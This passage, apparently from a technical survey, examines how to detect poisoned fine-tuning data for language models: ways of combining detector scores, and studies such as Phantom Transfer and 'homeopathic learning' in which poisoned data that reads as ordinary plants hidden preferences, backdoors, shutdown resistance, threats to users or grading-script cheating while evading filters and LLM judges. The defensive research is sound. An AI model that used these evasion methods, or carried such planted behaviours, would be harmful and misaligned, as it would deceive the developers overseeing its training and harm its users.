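Strict filtering made the dataset more dangerous when the poison had been rewritten. It left about 200 records, of which at least 91 were poisoned, so the poisoned share rose from 5% to about 45%. The resulting models scored between 3.30 and 4.01 for harmfulness, higher in all three cases than without filtering.

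## Combining several detector scores into one decision

Detectors that look for different traces miss different poison. For example, the oracle word filter missed the Israeli dishes, but the oracle judge caught them. Even detectors of the same kind can differ in what they miss. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) filtered Hindi training data by perplexity, using three language models in turn. Gemma-2B worked best when the trigger was a rare word, cutting the average attack success rate from 53% to 23%. LLaMA-2 worked best when the trigger was a whole sentence, cutting the rate from 62% to 26%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which model to pick, which is a good reason to use both.

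Layek and colleagues kept their three filters separate. To merge them, a defender would put their scores on a common scale, combine them into one score and set a threshold for that score.

### One scale

A perplexity of 300 and a frequency ratio of 50 are on different scales, so adding them makes no sense. The usual solution is to replace each score with its percentile on clean data, the share of trusted clean records that score lower. If 97% of clean records have a perplexity below 300, then 300 becomes 0.97. A detector that flags everything above 0.95 should then flag about 5% of similar clean data. Layek and colleagues set their thresholds at this level.

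The accuracy of the percentiles depends on the clean records used to compute them. The clean sets in the Hindi experiments held between 309 and 1,200 texts, so the smallest had only about 15 texts above the threshold. That set is too small for setting a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. Percentiles also discard how far apart the scores are. If no clean record has a perplexity above 250, then perplexities of 300 and 30,000 both become 1.

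A defender without clean data can instead rank the suspect dataset's records against each other. But a cutoff at the top 5% flags 5% of the records even when none are poisoned.

### Any, all or most

The simplest rules combine yes-or-no decisions, for example by flagging a record if any detector flags it. Suppose three detectors each have 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. All three miss a poisoned record with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so this rule has 93.6% recall. But it also flags 14.3% of clean records, because the probability that all three detectors pass a clean record is 0.95³, or 85.7%.

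| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of records are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Any of the three | 93.6% | 14.3% | 6% |
| At least two | 64.8% | 0.73% | 47% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0125% | 95% |

Flagging a record when any detector fires increases both recall and false alarms, while requiring all detectors to fire reduces both. Requiring two out of three gives higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single detector, because two independent detectors rarely raise a false alarm on the same record.

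A defender who uses the "any" rule but can tolerate only 5% false positives overall has to tighten each detector to a false positive rate of about 1.7%. Each detector then catches less, so the real gain is smaller than the increase from 60% to 93.6%.

The "any" rule suits a defender who has more records than they need. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) uses it to protect a system that looks up written rules before making a decision. The system retrieves ten candidate rules but needs only three, so it can lose some good ones and still have enough. Its two detectors are designed to complement each other. One flags rules that lie far from the normal ones, and the other looks for rules made to resemble the average so that the first detector misses them.

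### Detectors that make the same mistakes

This arithmetic holds only if the detectors are independent. Three copies of one detector always agree, so every rule gives 60% recall and 5% false positives. Real detectors fall between full independence and full agreement. Suppose that the three detectors act as copies of one another on half of the records and independently on the other half, which gives each pair a correlation of 0.5.

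| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 76.8% | 9.6% |
| At least two | 62.4% | 2.9% |
| All three | 40.8% | 2.5% |

The "any" rule loses about half of its extra recall. The "all" rule is hurt more, because its main benefit is a low false-positive rate, and that rate rises 200-fold, from 0.0125% to 2.5%. A defender who relies on agreement to keep false alarms rare therefore needs to know that the detectors don't wrongly flag the same clean records. Clean records in rare dialects or on unusual subjects are likely to be flagged by several detectors at once.

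The overlap can also differ between poisoned and clean records. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested five text detectors against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It is one of the few direct comparisons of combination rules on text, although the text isn't training data.

| Rule | Average recall | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% |
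| Any of the five | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Majority of the five | 5.9% | 0% |

The detectors rarely raised false alarms on the same text, so the "any" rule's false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the five individual rates. They often caught the same attacks, however, so the rule caught 31% of attacks, compared with about 46% if their misses had been independent. The detectors mostly responded to explicit instructions, and all five missed every piece of web text from one attack that contained no such instructions. Combining them still helped in some cases, such as malicious emails and messages, where the best single detector caught 55% and the combination caught 71%.

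The majority rule did badly partly because two of the five detectors caught nothing, so the other three all had to agree to reach a majority. A detector that catches nothing does little harm under the "any" rule if it raises few false alarms, but under a majority rule it amounts to a vote against every flag.

Adding detectors also doesn't help when none of them can detect the poison. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines signals from wording, contradictions, outliers and formatting to find poisoned documents among those a model retrieves. If an attacker changes only a value in an otherwise normal document, none of these signals reveals the change.

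*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports a case on images where both detectors failed together. The combined score averaged each record's percentile under spectral signatures with a yes-or-no flag from activation clustering. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, it raised the AUROC to 0.963, from 0.811 for spectral signatures alone. With 10% poison, clustering flagged nothing, and the AUROC fell to 0.545 for both spectral signatures and the combined score, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

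Clustering probably failed because the poison had grown to half of the target class, and the method ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class to avoid false alarms. Tamang has no explanation for why spectral signatures failed at the same point.

Requiring detectors to agree can also lower recall without reducing false alarms. In one of Tamang's runs on chest X-rays, clustering alone caught every poisoned image with no false alarms. Flagging only the images that both detectors flagged cut recall to 61.7%.

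### Adding up the evidence

Counting flags treats every detector alike, but a flag from a detector that almost never raises false alarms should count for more. A likelihood ratio measures how much more. It divides the probability of a score on a poisoned record by the probability of the same score on a clean one. If the detectors are independent, their ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

L = Σ ln[P(sₖ | poisoned) / P(sₖ | clean)]

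where sₖ is the score from detector k. For each of the three equal detectors above, a flag adds ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, and the absence of a flag adds ln(0.40/0.95), or −0.87. One flag gives a total of 0.75, two give 4.1 and three give 7.5. With equal detectors this is just another way of counting flags.

The result changes when the detectors have different recall and false-positive rates. Suppose a word filter has 30% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, while an LLM judge has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

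| Word filter | LLM judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 7.8 |
| Flags | Doesn't flag | 4.2 |
| Doesn't flag | Flags | 1.7 |
| Doesn't flag | Doesn't flag | −1.9 |

A flag from the word filter outweighs the judge's disagreement. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an example is clean, because the filter misses most poison. If the detectors give yes-or-no decisions, a single fixed weight per detector can reproduce these sums, but with continuous scores the evidence may not increase linearly with the score.

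By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same scores has higher recall at the same false-positive rate, provided the probabilities are right. The defender can estimate how clean records score, but has to know the attack to know how poisoned records score. Correlation between detectors also makes the sum overstate the evidence. Three flags from copies of one detector would add up to 7.5, which multiplies the odds by 1,728, when the real evidence is 2.48, which multiplies them by 12.

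### A weighted sum

Without those probabilities, a defender can choose the weights by hand. Suppose a defender scores whole datasets with

S = 0.4 × keyword + 0.35 × concentration + 0.25 × attribute

and flags any dataset with S above 0.5. The three inputs, each between 0 and 1, come from a keyword screen, a measure of domain concentration and a search for attribute clusters. The scores below are invented.

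| Dataset | Keyword | Concentration | Attribute | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious backdoor | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Legitimate medical data | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Biographical facts diluted in ordinary data | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The sum doesn't distinguish the backdoor from the medical data, although their individual detector scores are very different. The hidden biography falls well below the threshold, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also flag the medical data. The attribute detector could never trigger a flag alone, because even its maximum score adds only 0.25 to the sum.

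Different weights would fix this example. With weights of 0.3 for keywords, 0 for concentration and 0.7 for attributes, the backdoor scores 0.37, the biography 0.35 and the medical data 0.30, so a threshold of 0.33 separates the first two from the medical data. But to find these weights, the defender would need to know already which datasets are poisoned. The new weights would also give a score of at least 0.63 to a harmless set of notes for a museum guide with an attribute score of 0.9. Changing the scale of the concentration score is probably a better fix. If the medical data were ranked against other medical datasets, its concentration might be 0.5 instead of 0.95, which would lower its sum under the original weights to 0.37.

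Weights can also accidentally give one detector a veto. *MEMSAD* (2026), which deals with poison in the stored memory of AI agents, tried weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 and flagged texts whose weighted sum exceeded 0.50. If each detector gives only 0 or 1, the second and third together reach exactly 0.50, so no text is flagged unless the first detector responds. That detector checks for a watermark, which one of the tested attacks bypasses. The final version flags a text if any of four detectors does. Each has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, so the combined rate is at most 4%.

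Similar measurements can also dominate a sum simply because there are many of them. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026), a method for filtering fine-tuning data that mixes text with other media, combines measurements of a model's attention with measurements of its output. It gives the two groups equal total weight, however many measurements each contains. It then sets the threshold at a high percentile of the combined score on matched control records. Setting the threshold on the combined score is important because, if three scores each exceed their own limits 5% of the time, their sum won't generally exceed the sum of those limits 5% of the time.

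### Agreement between rankings

*TraceGuard*, from September 2026, replaces the sum with agreement between rankings. It filters pairs of images and text rather than text alone, and it works before training, without knowing the attack or how much of the data is poisoned. It assumes that a small set of poisoned pairs must pull the model in the same direction to have any effect, so the pairs tend to share something even if each one looks normal.

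Two ready-made encoders turn the images and texts into embeddings, and the method finds each pair's ten nearest neighbours in both. It then computes six features.

| Feature | What makes a pair suspicious |
|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Its text is unlike the texts of pairs with similar images |
| Text-to-image support | Its image is unlike the images of pairs with similar texts |
| Neighbour disagreement | Going to similar images and then to similar texts leads to different pairs than the reverse order |
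| Support gap | It is much closer to its neighbours in one medium than in the other |
| Text-span frequency | It contains a phrase that recurs often in the dataset |
| Erasure gain | Deleting one phrase makes its text fit those of similar images better |

Each pair gets a percentile within the dataset on each of six features, and the method builds five rankings from these percentiles. One ranking combines the two support features, one uses neighbour disagreement alone, and two each use the higher of the percentiles for erasure gain and another feature. The last uses each pair's highest percentile on any feature. A pair's agreement count is the number of rankings, from 0 to 5, in which it falls in the top 10%.

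The method then picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest agreement counts and decides how far down to cut. For a top share p, the contrast c is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. The method chooses the cut that maximises p(c − 2) and requires c to be at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 4 and the rest average 0.3. Then c is 3.7 and p(c − 2) is 0.05 × 1.7, or 0.085. If the top 10% average 2.8 and the rest 0.2, p(c − 2) is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, so the method cuts at 5%.

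The last step tries to improve the set of selected pairs. If many of them share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, the method can instead select every pair that contains the phrase, including some below the cut. It can also end the selection where a feature's values drop sharply. In one attack, this refinement raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%. Moving the cut could not have improved both.

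Across 19 attacks, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. The method's recall never fell below 90%, though its false-positive rate reached 16.2% in one dataset. Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate, or its equivalent, of at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks.

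Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control run, removing all of the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

### Why averaging the rankings failed

The developers also tried averaging the six percentiles and removing the same number of pairs. On the five attacks they tested, this left attack success rates of 24% to 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

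Averaging the feature scores fails here because different features expose different attacks. At a 5% false-positive rate, neighbour disagreement alone caught 90% of the poison in one attack and 9% in another, while text-span frequency caught 2% in the first and all of it in the second. A poisoned pair at the 99th percentile on one feature and the 50th on the other five averages 58, so a clean pair at the 65th percentile on all six would be removed before it.

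This comparison used one training run per attack, but the differences are large. Removing a fixed 5% of the data also did badly, leaving 59% to 100%.

### Where agreement breaks down

In a test that varied the poisoning rate of the BadCLIP++ attack, the filter removed 10% of each dataset but caught no poisoned pairs at any of the four rates tested between zero and 5%. Low rates can't fully explain this, because the filter caught every poisoned pair in the main test of the same attack, where the rate was about 0.3%, calculated from that test's figures. The filter may be sensitive to which clean pairs surround the poison. Against another attack, its recall fell from 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 3.4% at 20%.

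Attackers who knew the method had mixed success. Varying the wording of the target text did not hide two of the three attacks in this test. Changing the images as well cut recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. For the third attack, just two alternative wordings were enough to evade detection without this loss of effectiveness. Recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

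When a dataset contains several attacks, one can also mask another because the method removes only one set of related pairs. In a mixture of two attacks, it caught all the poison from one but only 4.7% from the other. Recall also depends on the encoder. On BadCLIP++, it was 100% with one encoder and 1% with another.

The method also can't reliably show that a dataset is clean. On poison-free data, it removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in single-source datasets and 20% of the pairs in a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from one source and under 6% from another, so a developer could lose much of a legitimate source without noticing. Requiring agreement among features didn't prevent the removal of clean data. In one clean dataset, the filter removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three features, compared with 5% of pairs overall.

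Five of the six features in *TraceGuard* compare images with text, so the method can't run on text-only documents. A defender might compare prompts with responses instead, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Combined filters for text

Measured results for text are scarcer and weaker. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, April 2026) tested a combined filter on fine-tuning data for models that write hardware code, which engineers use to build chips. The poisoned records pair a trigger in the prompt with code that contains a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit.

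The first part of the filter gives each prompt a risk score. The researchers scored prompts by suspicious words and numeric conditions, then trained a small model to predict this score from the prompt's embedding. The model can therefore recognise wording close to the listed terms, but the scores it was trained on came from a keyword list. The second part turns the code into a graph of how data flows through the circuit, and a classifier rejects graphs that look like Trojans. The filter uses the two outputs separately instead of combining them into one score. It removes the records the classifier rejects, then uses the risk score to pick the safest of several rewordings of each remaining prompt.

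The method also has a part that works after training, when another model rewords each user's request before the trained model sees it.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Attack success, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtering the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording requests | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Filtering alone had almost no effect. The difference it made amounts to a few of the 125 test prompts and could be chance. Nearly all of the gain came from rewording, which isn't data-level detection. For one of the five circuit designs, adding the filter to rewording raised the attack success rate from 12% to 28% in one model and from 20% to 32% in the other.

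Rezakhani and colleagues don't report the filter's recall, so it is hard to tell why it failed. It may have missed much of the poison, or the few poisoned records it left may have been enough to compromise the model. The rewording result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had the test prompts reworded to remove or change terms that looked like triggers.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, got much better results on data for models that summarise text. Their method first trains a model on the suspect data, estimates how strongly each record influenced the model's behaviour on about 1,000 clean documents, and keeps the most influential records. It then checks those records for changed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors or bias. It flags a record only if both steps select it, which is a form of the "all" rule. Between 85% and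 92% of the flagged records were poisoned.

These figures come from datasets with at least 2.5% poison, and precision would be far lower if poison were rare. The second-stage checks also match the four kinds of attack in the study, so the defender already knew what sort of harm to look for. The full defence, which also makes the model unlearn the flagged records, restored 85% of the model's original behaviour, but only 78% to 82% when attackers adapted, for instance by writing poison with less influence on the model.

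Combining detectors helps little when each is close to chance. On Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned mathematics questions, the "any" rule would reach only 43% recall even if the best detector (39%) and the LLM judge (4%) caught no records in common. It would also add all of the judge's false alarms. The researchers also gave their anomaly detectors an advantage by setting the share of records to flag to match the share of poison in the original mixture.

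### Averages over a whole dataset

A developer may want one score for a whole dataset instead of one for every record, but averaging the record scores hides a small number of poisoned records. Even with a perfect detector that gives poisoned records 0 and clean records 1, a dataset with 100 poisoned records in 10,000 averages 0.99.

LatticeFlow's *Data Poisoning*, a published evaluation for training datasets, averages scores from an LLM judge, which gives each record 0 if it finds a trigger or a harmful response and 1 otherwise. According to the evaluation's guide, a score of 0.95 means that 5% of the data is poisoned, which is enough to plant a backdoor, and that the dataset needs repair before training. The guide describes 1.0 as safe but gives no guidance for scores in between. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned records in 100,000 to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, and such a dataset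 would score at least 0.9991.

False alarms make the average score even harder to interpret. The basic judge in Draganov and colleagues' work flagged 7.8% of clean records. At that rate, a fully clean dataset would score about 0.92, lower than the 0.95 that a dataset with 5% poison would score if the judge made no errors. An earlier version of the LatticeFlow evaluation also scored records with a possible trigger but a harmless response at 0.5, so 200 such records in 10,000 would lower the average as much as 100 poisoned ones.

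The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a system averages over the documents it retrieves. *Trustworthy RAG* weights each document's probability of being poisoned by its relevance to the question, so that a suspicious but irrelevant document doesn't dominate. If ten documents are equally relevant, and one has a probability of 1 while the rest have 0, the weighted average is only 0.1.

Listing the flagged records avoids the problem, and averaging over smaller groups can too. If the 100 poisoned records in the first example came from one contributor who supplied 200 records in total, that contributor's average would be 0.50, while the average for the whole dataset would still be 0.99.

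## Poisoned datasets that read like ordinary data

Combining detectors helps only if at least one of them responds to the poison. Three 2026 studies produced datasets that change a model's behaviour even though nearly every record reads like ordinary training data.

All three draw on a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, described in Willison's *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a model with a preference for owls continued lists of numbers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on these lists, its answer to a question about its favourite animal changed from the dolphin to the owl. The effect seemed hard to exploit because it almost disappeared when the two models had different origins.

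### Short answers with a hidden preference

In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues got around this limit with Phantom Transfer. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while writing very short answers to everyday prompts, then deleted the answers that hinted at the target. The remaining data looks like data for teaching a model to be brief. For example, in the dataset favouring the United Kingdom, the answer to a request to explain what an API is reads "A software intermediary."

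The researchers trained four models on data written by Google's Gemma 3, then asked each for its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. On average, the models named the target in 51% of their answers, but they almost never did after training on clean short answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked up the preferences too, and named Ronald Reagan as its favourite president 84% of the time.

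The word filters and LLM judges that caught every poisoned record in some older attacks found very few in these datasets. The table gives the share of poisoned records that each one flagged.

| Detector | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic word filter | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Oracle word filter | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Basic judge | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
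| Oracle judge | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

All of these rates are below 6%, even for defenders who knew the target and the method. The basic word filter flagged poisoned data about as often as clean data (3.6%), and the basic judge flagged poisoned data less often than clean data (7.8%). However, the judge chose new themes for each dataset, so its rates are not strictly comparable.

Some of the oracle judge's flags look like traces of the preference. In the British dataset, the judge flagged the answer "Tea. Rain." to a request for two examples of a liquid, and the equation y = mx + c (American schools usually write y = mx + b). In the Catholic dataset, it flagged a sentence about an aunt washing someone's feet. But an unpoisoned dataset could easily contain all of these.

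The oracle judge's low detection rate is also partly a result of how the researchers made the data. They had already used the same language model, with a description of the attack, to delete suspicious answers. A real attacker could do this too, but might not know which judge the defender uses, and a different one might catch more.

### Attack success after eleven defences

A filter with low recall could still stop the attack if it removed the records that matter most, so the researchers also trained models on the data after applying each of eleven defences, including random deletion. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, named the target after this training.

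| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Random deletion | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Basic word filter | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Oracle word filter | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Basic judge | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Oracle judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
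| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. For the first six defences, the averages over 16 runs, covering all four models and all four targets, were 56% for random deletion, 52% and 53% for the word filters, 53% and 48% for the judges, and 36% for paraphrasing. Random deletion is very unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the gap between its 56% and the 51% without any defence is probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly did better than no defence.

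Paraphrasing didn't always work, however. In one answer, it changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags", removing an obviously British expression, yet GPT-4.1 mini named the United Kingdom slightly more often after paraphrasing than before.

The results for the four embedding methods are weaker evidence than they look. These methods search for a minority of records that differ from the rest, but every record in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare with. The methods also used a ready-made embedding model instead of activations from a model trained on the suspect data. The test shows that they fail on a fully poisoned dataset, but not how well they would work on a mixed one.

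The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples of clean data and of all four poisons, which no real defender would have. It still picked the right one of the five only 30% or 40% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best and stopped only that attack. This suggests that the poison leaves a learnable trace, at least for some targets. But the Stalin results vary a lot between runs. In OLMo-2, an open model, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with no defence and 35% after random deletion.

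### What the poison might be

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, admit that they don't know what the poison is and can't point to it in the data, even when they know the target. The attack survives when the oracle judge deletes records that suggest the target, so the poison isn't confined to those records. Nor is it just in the choice of words, since the attack also survives paraphrasing.

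Openly biased text can be less effective at passing on a preference. The researchers made another set of answers by adjusting the writing model's activations to favour the target, and left in answers that praised it outright. Models trained on those answers named the target or something similar at most 26% of the time. The researchers' best guess is that language models learn shared associations in pretraining, which link faint patterns of wording and framing to a person or a country. This would explain why the preference passes between unrelated models, and why answers to open-ended prompts carry more of it. In a test with 5,000 records, training on answers to the most open-ended prompts produced the preference more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open ones.

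An attacker can't choose the target freely. In tests with 30 public figures as targets, 11 were named at least 10 percentage points more often by the largest of three models after poisoning. The effect was strong for Neil Armstrong and Nelson Mandela, but none of the three models changed at all for George Orwell or Pablo Picasso. GPT-4.1 also failed to write effective data in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it resisted the instruction to admire him.

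The attack also has side effects that a developer might notice. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on the poisoned Gemma 3 data. It scored 56% after training on clean short answers from Gemma 3.

### Why the share matters here

Phantom Transfer's effectiveness depends on the percentage of poisoned records. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. For the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, however, about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

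A reader's comment on the follow-up post offers a plausible explanation. Clean records without a trigger don't teach a model how to respond when the trigger appears, so they don't weaken a backdoor. But a general preference affects every answer, so training on any clean answer weakens it.

Anthropic considers it unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of pretraining data, so Phantom Transfer seems mainly dangerous in fine-tuning, where one supplier might provide much of the dataset. Adding clean data should weaken the attack, but Draganov and colleagues point out that the defender needs enough trustworthy data.

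The method can also plant a backdoor. Models trained on a dataset that was half clean favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and this effect survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much worse.

The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't afford to repeat each run, tested only fine-tuning on example answers, and didn't test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. They also note that their method suits only tasks where short answers are welcome. They recommend testing the trained model as well, although such tests had mixed success on this attack.

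### Poison that needs clean data

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues reported this effect in November 2026 and call it homeopathic learning. In the German experiment, adding 100,000 clean number lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the rate of German answers to Michael from 0% to 72%.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. When the researchers varied the poisoned share of a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and was 0% when all were clean or all were poisoned.

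The answers in the bird-name experiment come from a book, so it doesn't use subliminal learning. Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes an earlier study in which a model trained to give outdated bird names described the telegraph as a major recent invention. The effect had been much weaker in smaller open models. Clarke and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 records in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an outdated name. The model then answered Michael like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 records in which James and Alice get current names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%. The language model that judged the answers was lenient, so both rates may be too high, but this can't easily explain the difference between them.

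None of these records is harmful or even false, so a detector that judges one record at a time cannot catch this kind of poisoning.

So far, the effect is smaller for harmful behaviour. The training records showed a model cheating on small tasks after an instruction that asked it only to pass the grading script. Trained on these records alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the same instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the records showed cheating and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4%.

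### Explaining the effect with a regression

The researchers explain homeopathic learning with a simple regression that predicts German from two features of a record: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael).

In the poisoned records, the name Michael and the list task always occur together, so either could explain the German influence. The regression penalises large changes to the model. The task feature is much larger than that of a single name, so a small change tied to the task is enough to fit the data. The model therefore links German to the lists. An ordinary chat with Michael contains no list, so the model answers in English.

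Clean records contain the task without the German influence, so the model cannot link German to the task and has to link it to the name instead. It then answers Michael in German in any conversation.

The share of the planted trait that appears in a chat with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalty on changes tied to the task and to the trigger. The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which gives these values:

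| Poisoned records | Clean records | Match q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

Adding more poison doesn't help the attack without clean data, and the clean data has to be related to the poison. Even slightly related clean data makes a big difference if there is enough of it, but the attack still needs a minimum amount of poison.

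When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German rate was 0%. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The effect also appeared in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models.

But the formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also leaves out the training algorithm, even though the backdoor never appeared in the German experiment when the researchers replaced the usual algorithm with a simpler one.

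### Screening each source separately

A developer who checks each supplier's data separately can miss this kind of poison, because the clean half of the attack may come from the developer's own data or from another supplier who may have done nothing wrong.

Screening the finished mixture for unusual words may not help either. In the German experiment, half of the 100,000 clean prompts had no name and the other half rotated through ten names, so each name appeared about 5,000 times. Michael also appeared 5,000 times, so the name would not stand out in a word count.

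A better test would be to mix each delivery with clean data for the same task, train a small model on the mixture, and question that model. The questions would also have to include the trigger, which the tester does not know. The tester could find candidates by looking for features that occur in only one delivery, such as a name, a template or a standard instruction.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from every record, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%. This would help only a defender who found the right feature, and some features, such as the subject of the text, can't be removed.

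### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Researchers designed the Phantom Transfer and bird-name examples by hand. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search for datasets that make a model show a chosen behaviour, resemble real fine-tuning data, and give readers no reason to expect the behaviour.

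The search generated or selected small datasets of about 150 records, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, and measured how often the behaviour appeared. A stronger model then checked the results. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed, covering eight behaviours that included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed, and talking like someone from the nineteenth century.

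One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Another, designed to make a model encourage self-harm, covers subjects such as thickening a beef stew and fixing a printer. Only 5 of 80 test answers showed any sign of the behaviour, but nothing in the sample records suggests it.

The researchers also trained five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the datasets, and 72% of the datasets induced their behaviour in all five. So the side effects depend largely on the data, and a defender might be able to predict them by reading it.

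Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and tried to pick the induced behaviour from the list of eight. Many datasets induced several of the behaviours, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86% of the time.

### What the 86% offers a defender

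Much of the model's score comes from one answer, "resisting shutdown". In 57% of its trials, the model named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to induce. In most of the other trials it answered "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets induced. Without credit for those answers, it would have scored about 64%. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right for 67% of the datasets, more often than the human participants were.

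The 57% is still well above the 12.5% expected from random guessing and the 21% the participants achieved. But the task was easier than a defender's. The model was told that every dataset induced one of eight listed behaviours, and it couldn't answer "none of these". The researchers had removed that option because models chose it too often in an early test. The test therefore gives no false-positive rate, which a defender would need before using the model to reject data.

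In a harder test, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to name up to four likely side effects of each dataset without a list to choose from. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For another 19%, none of its guesses matched at all. This test didn't include harmless datasets either.

A defender could still use such predictions to decide what to test for after training. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary test instead of the rejection of a legitimate dataset.

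### Choosing datasets that fool the judges

One of the search's main methods favoured datasets that a smaller judge rated as natural and harmless, and the final collection includes only those that this judge rated at least 95% benign. The researchers used different models for the final scores, which makes it less likely that the results reflect one judge's quirks. But the share of datasets that fool a judge still depends on the search, so it can't be used to estimate how often data that nobody has optimised would do so.

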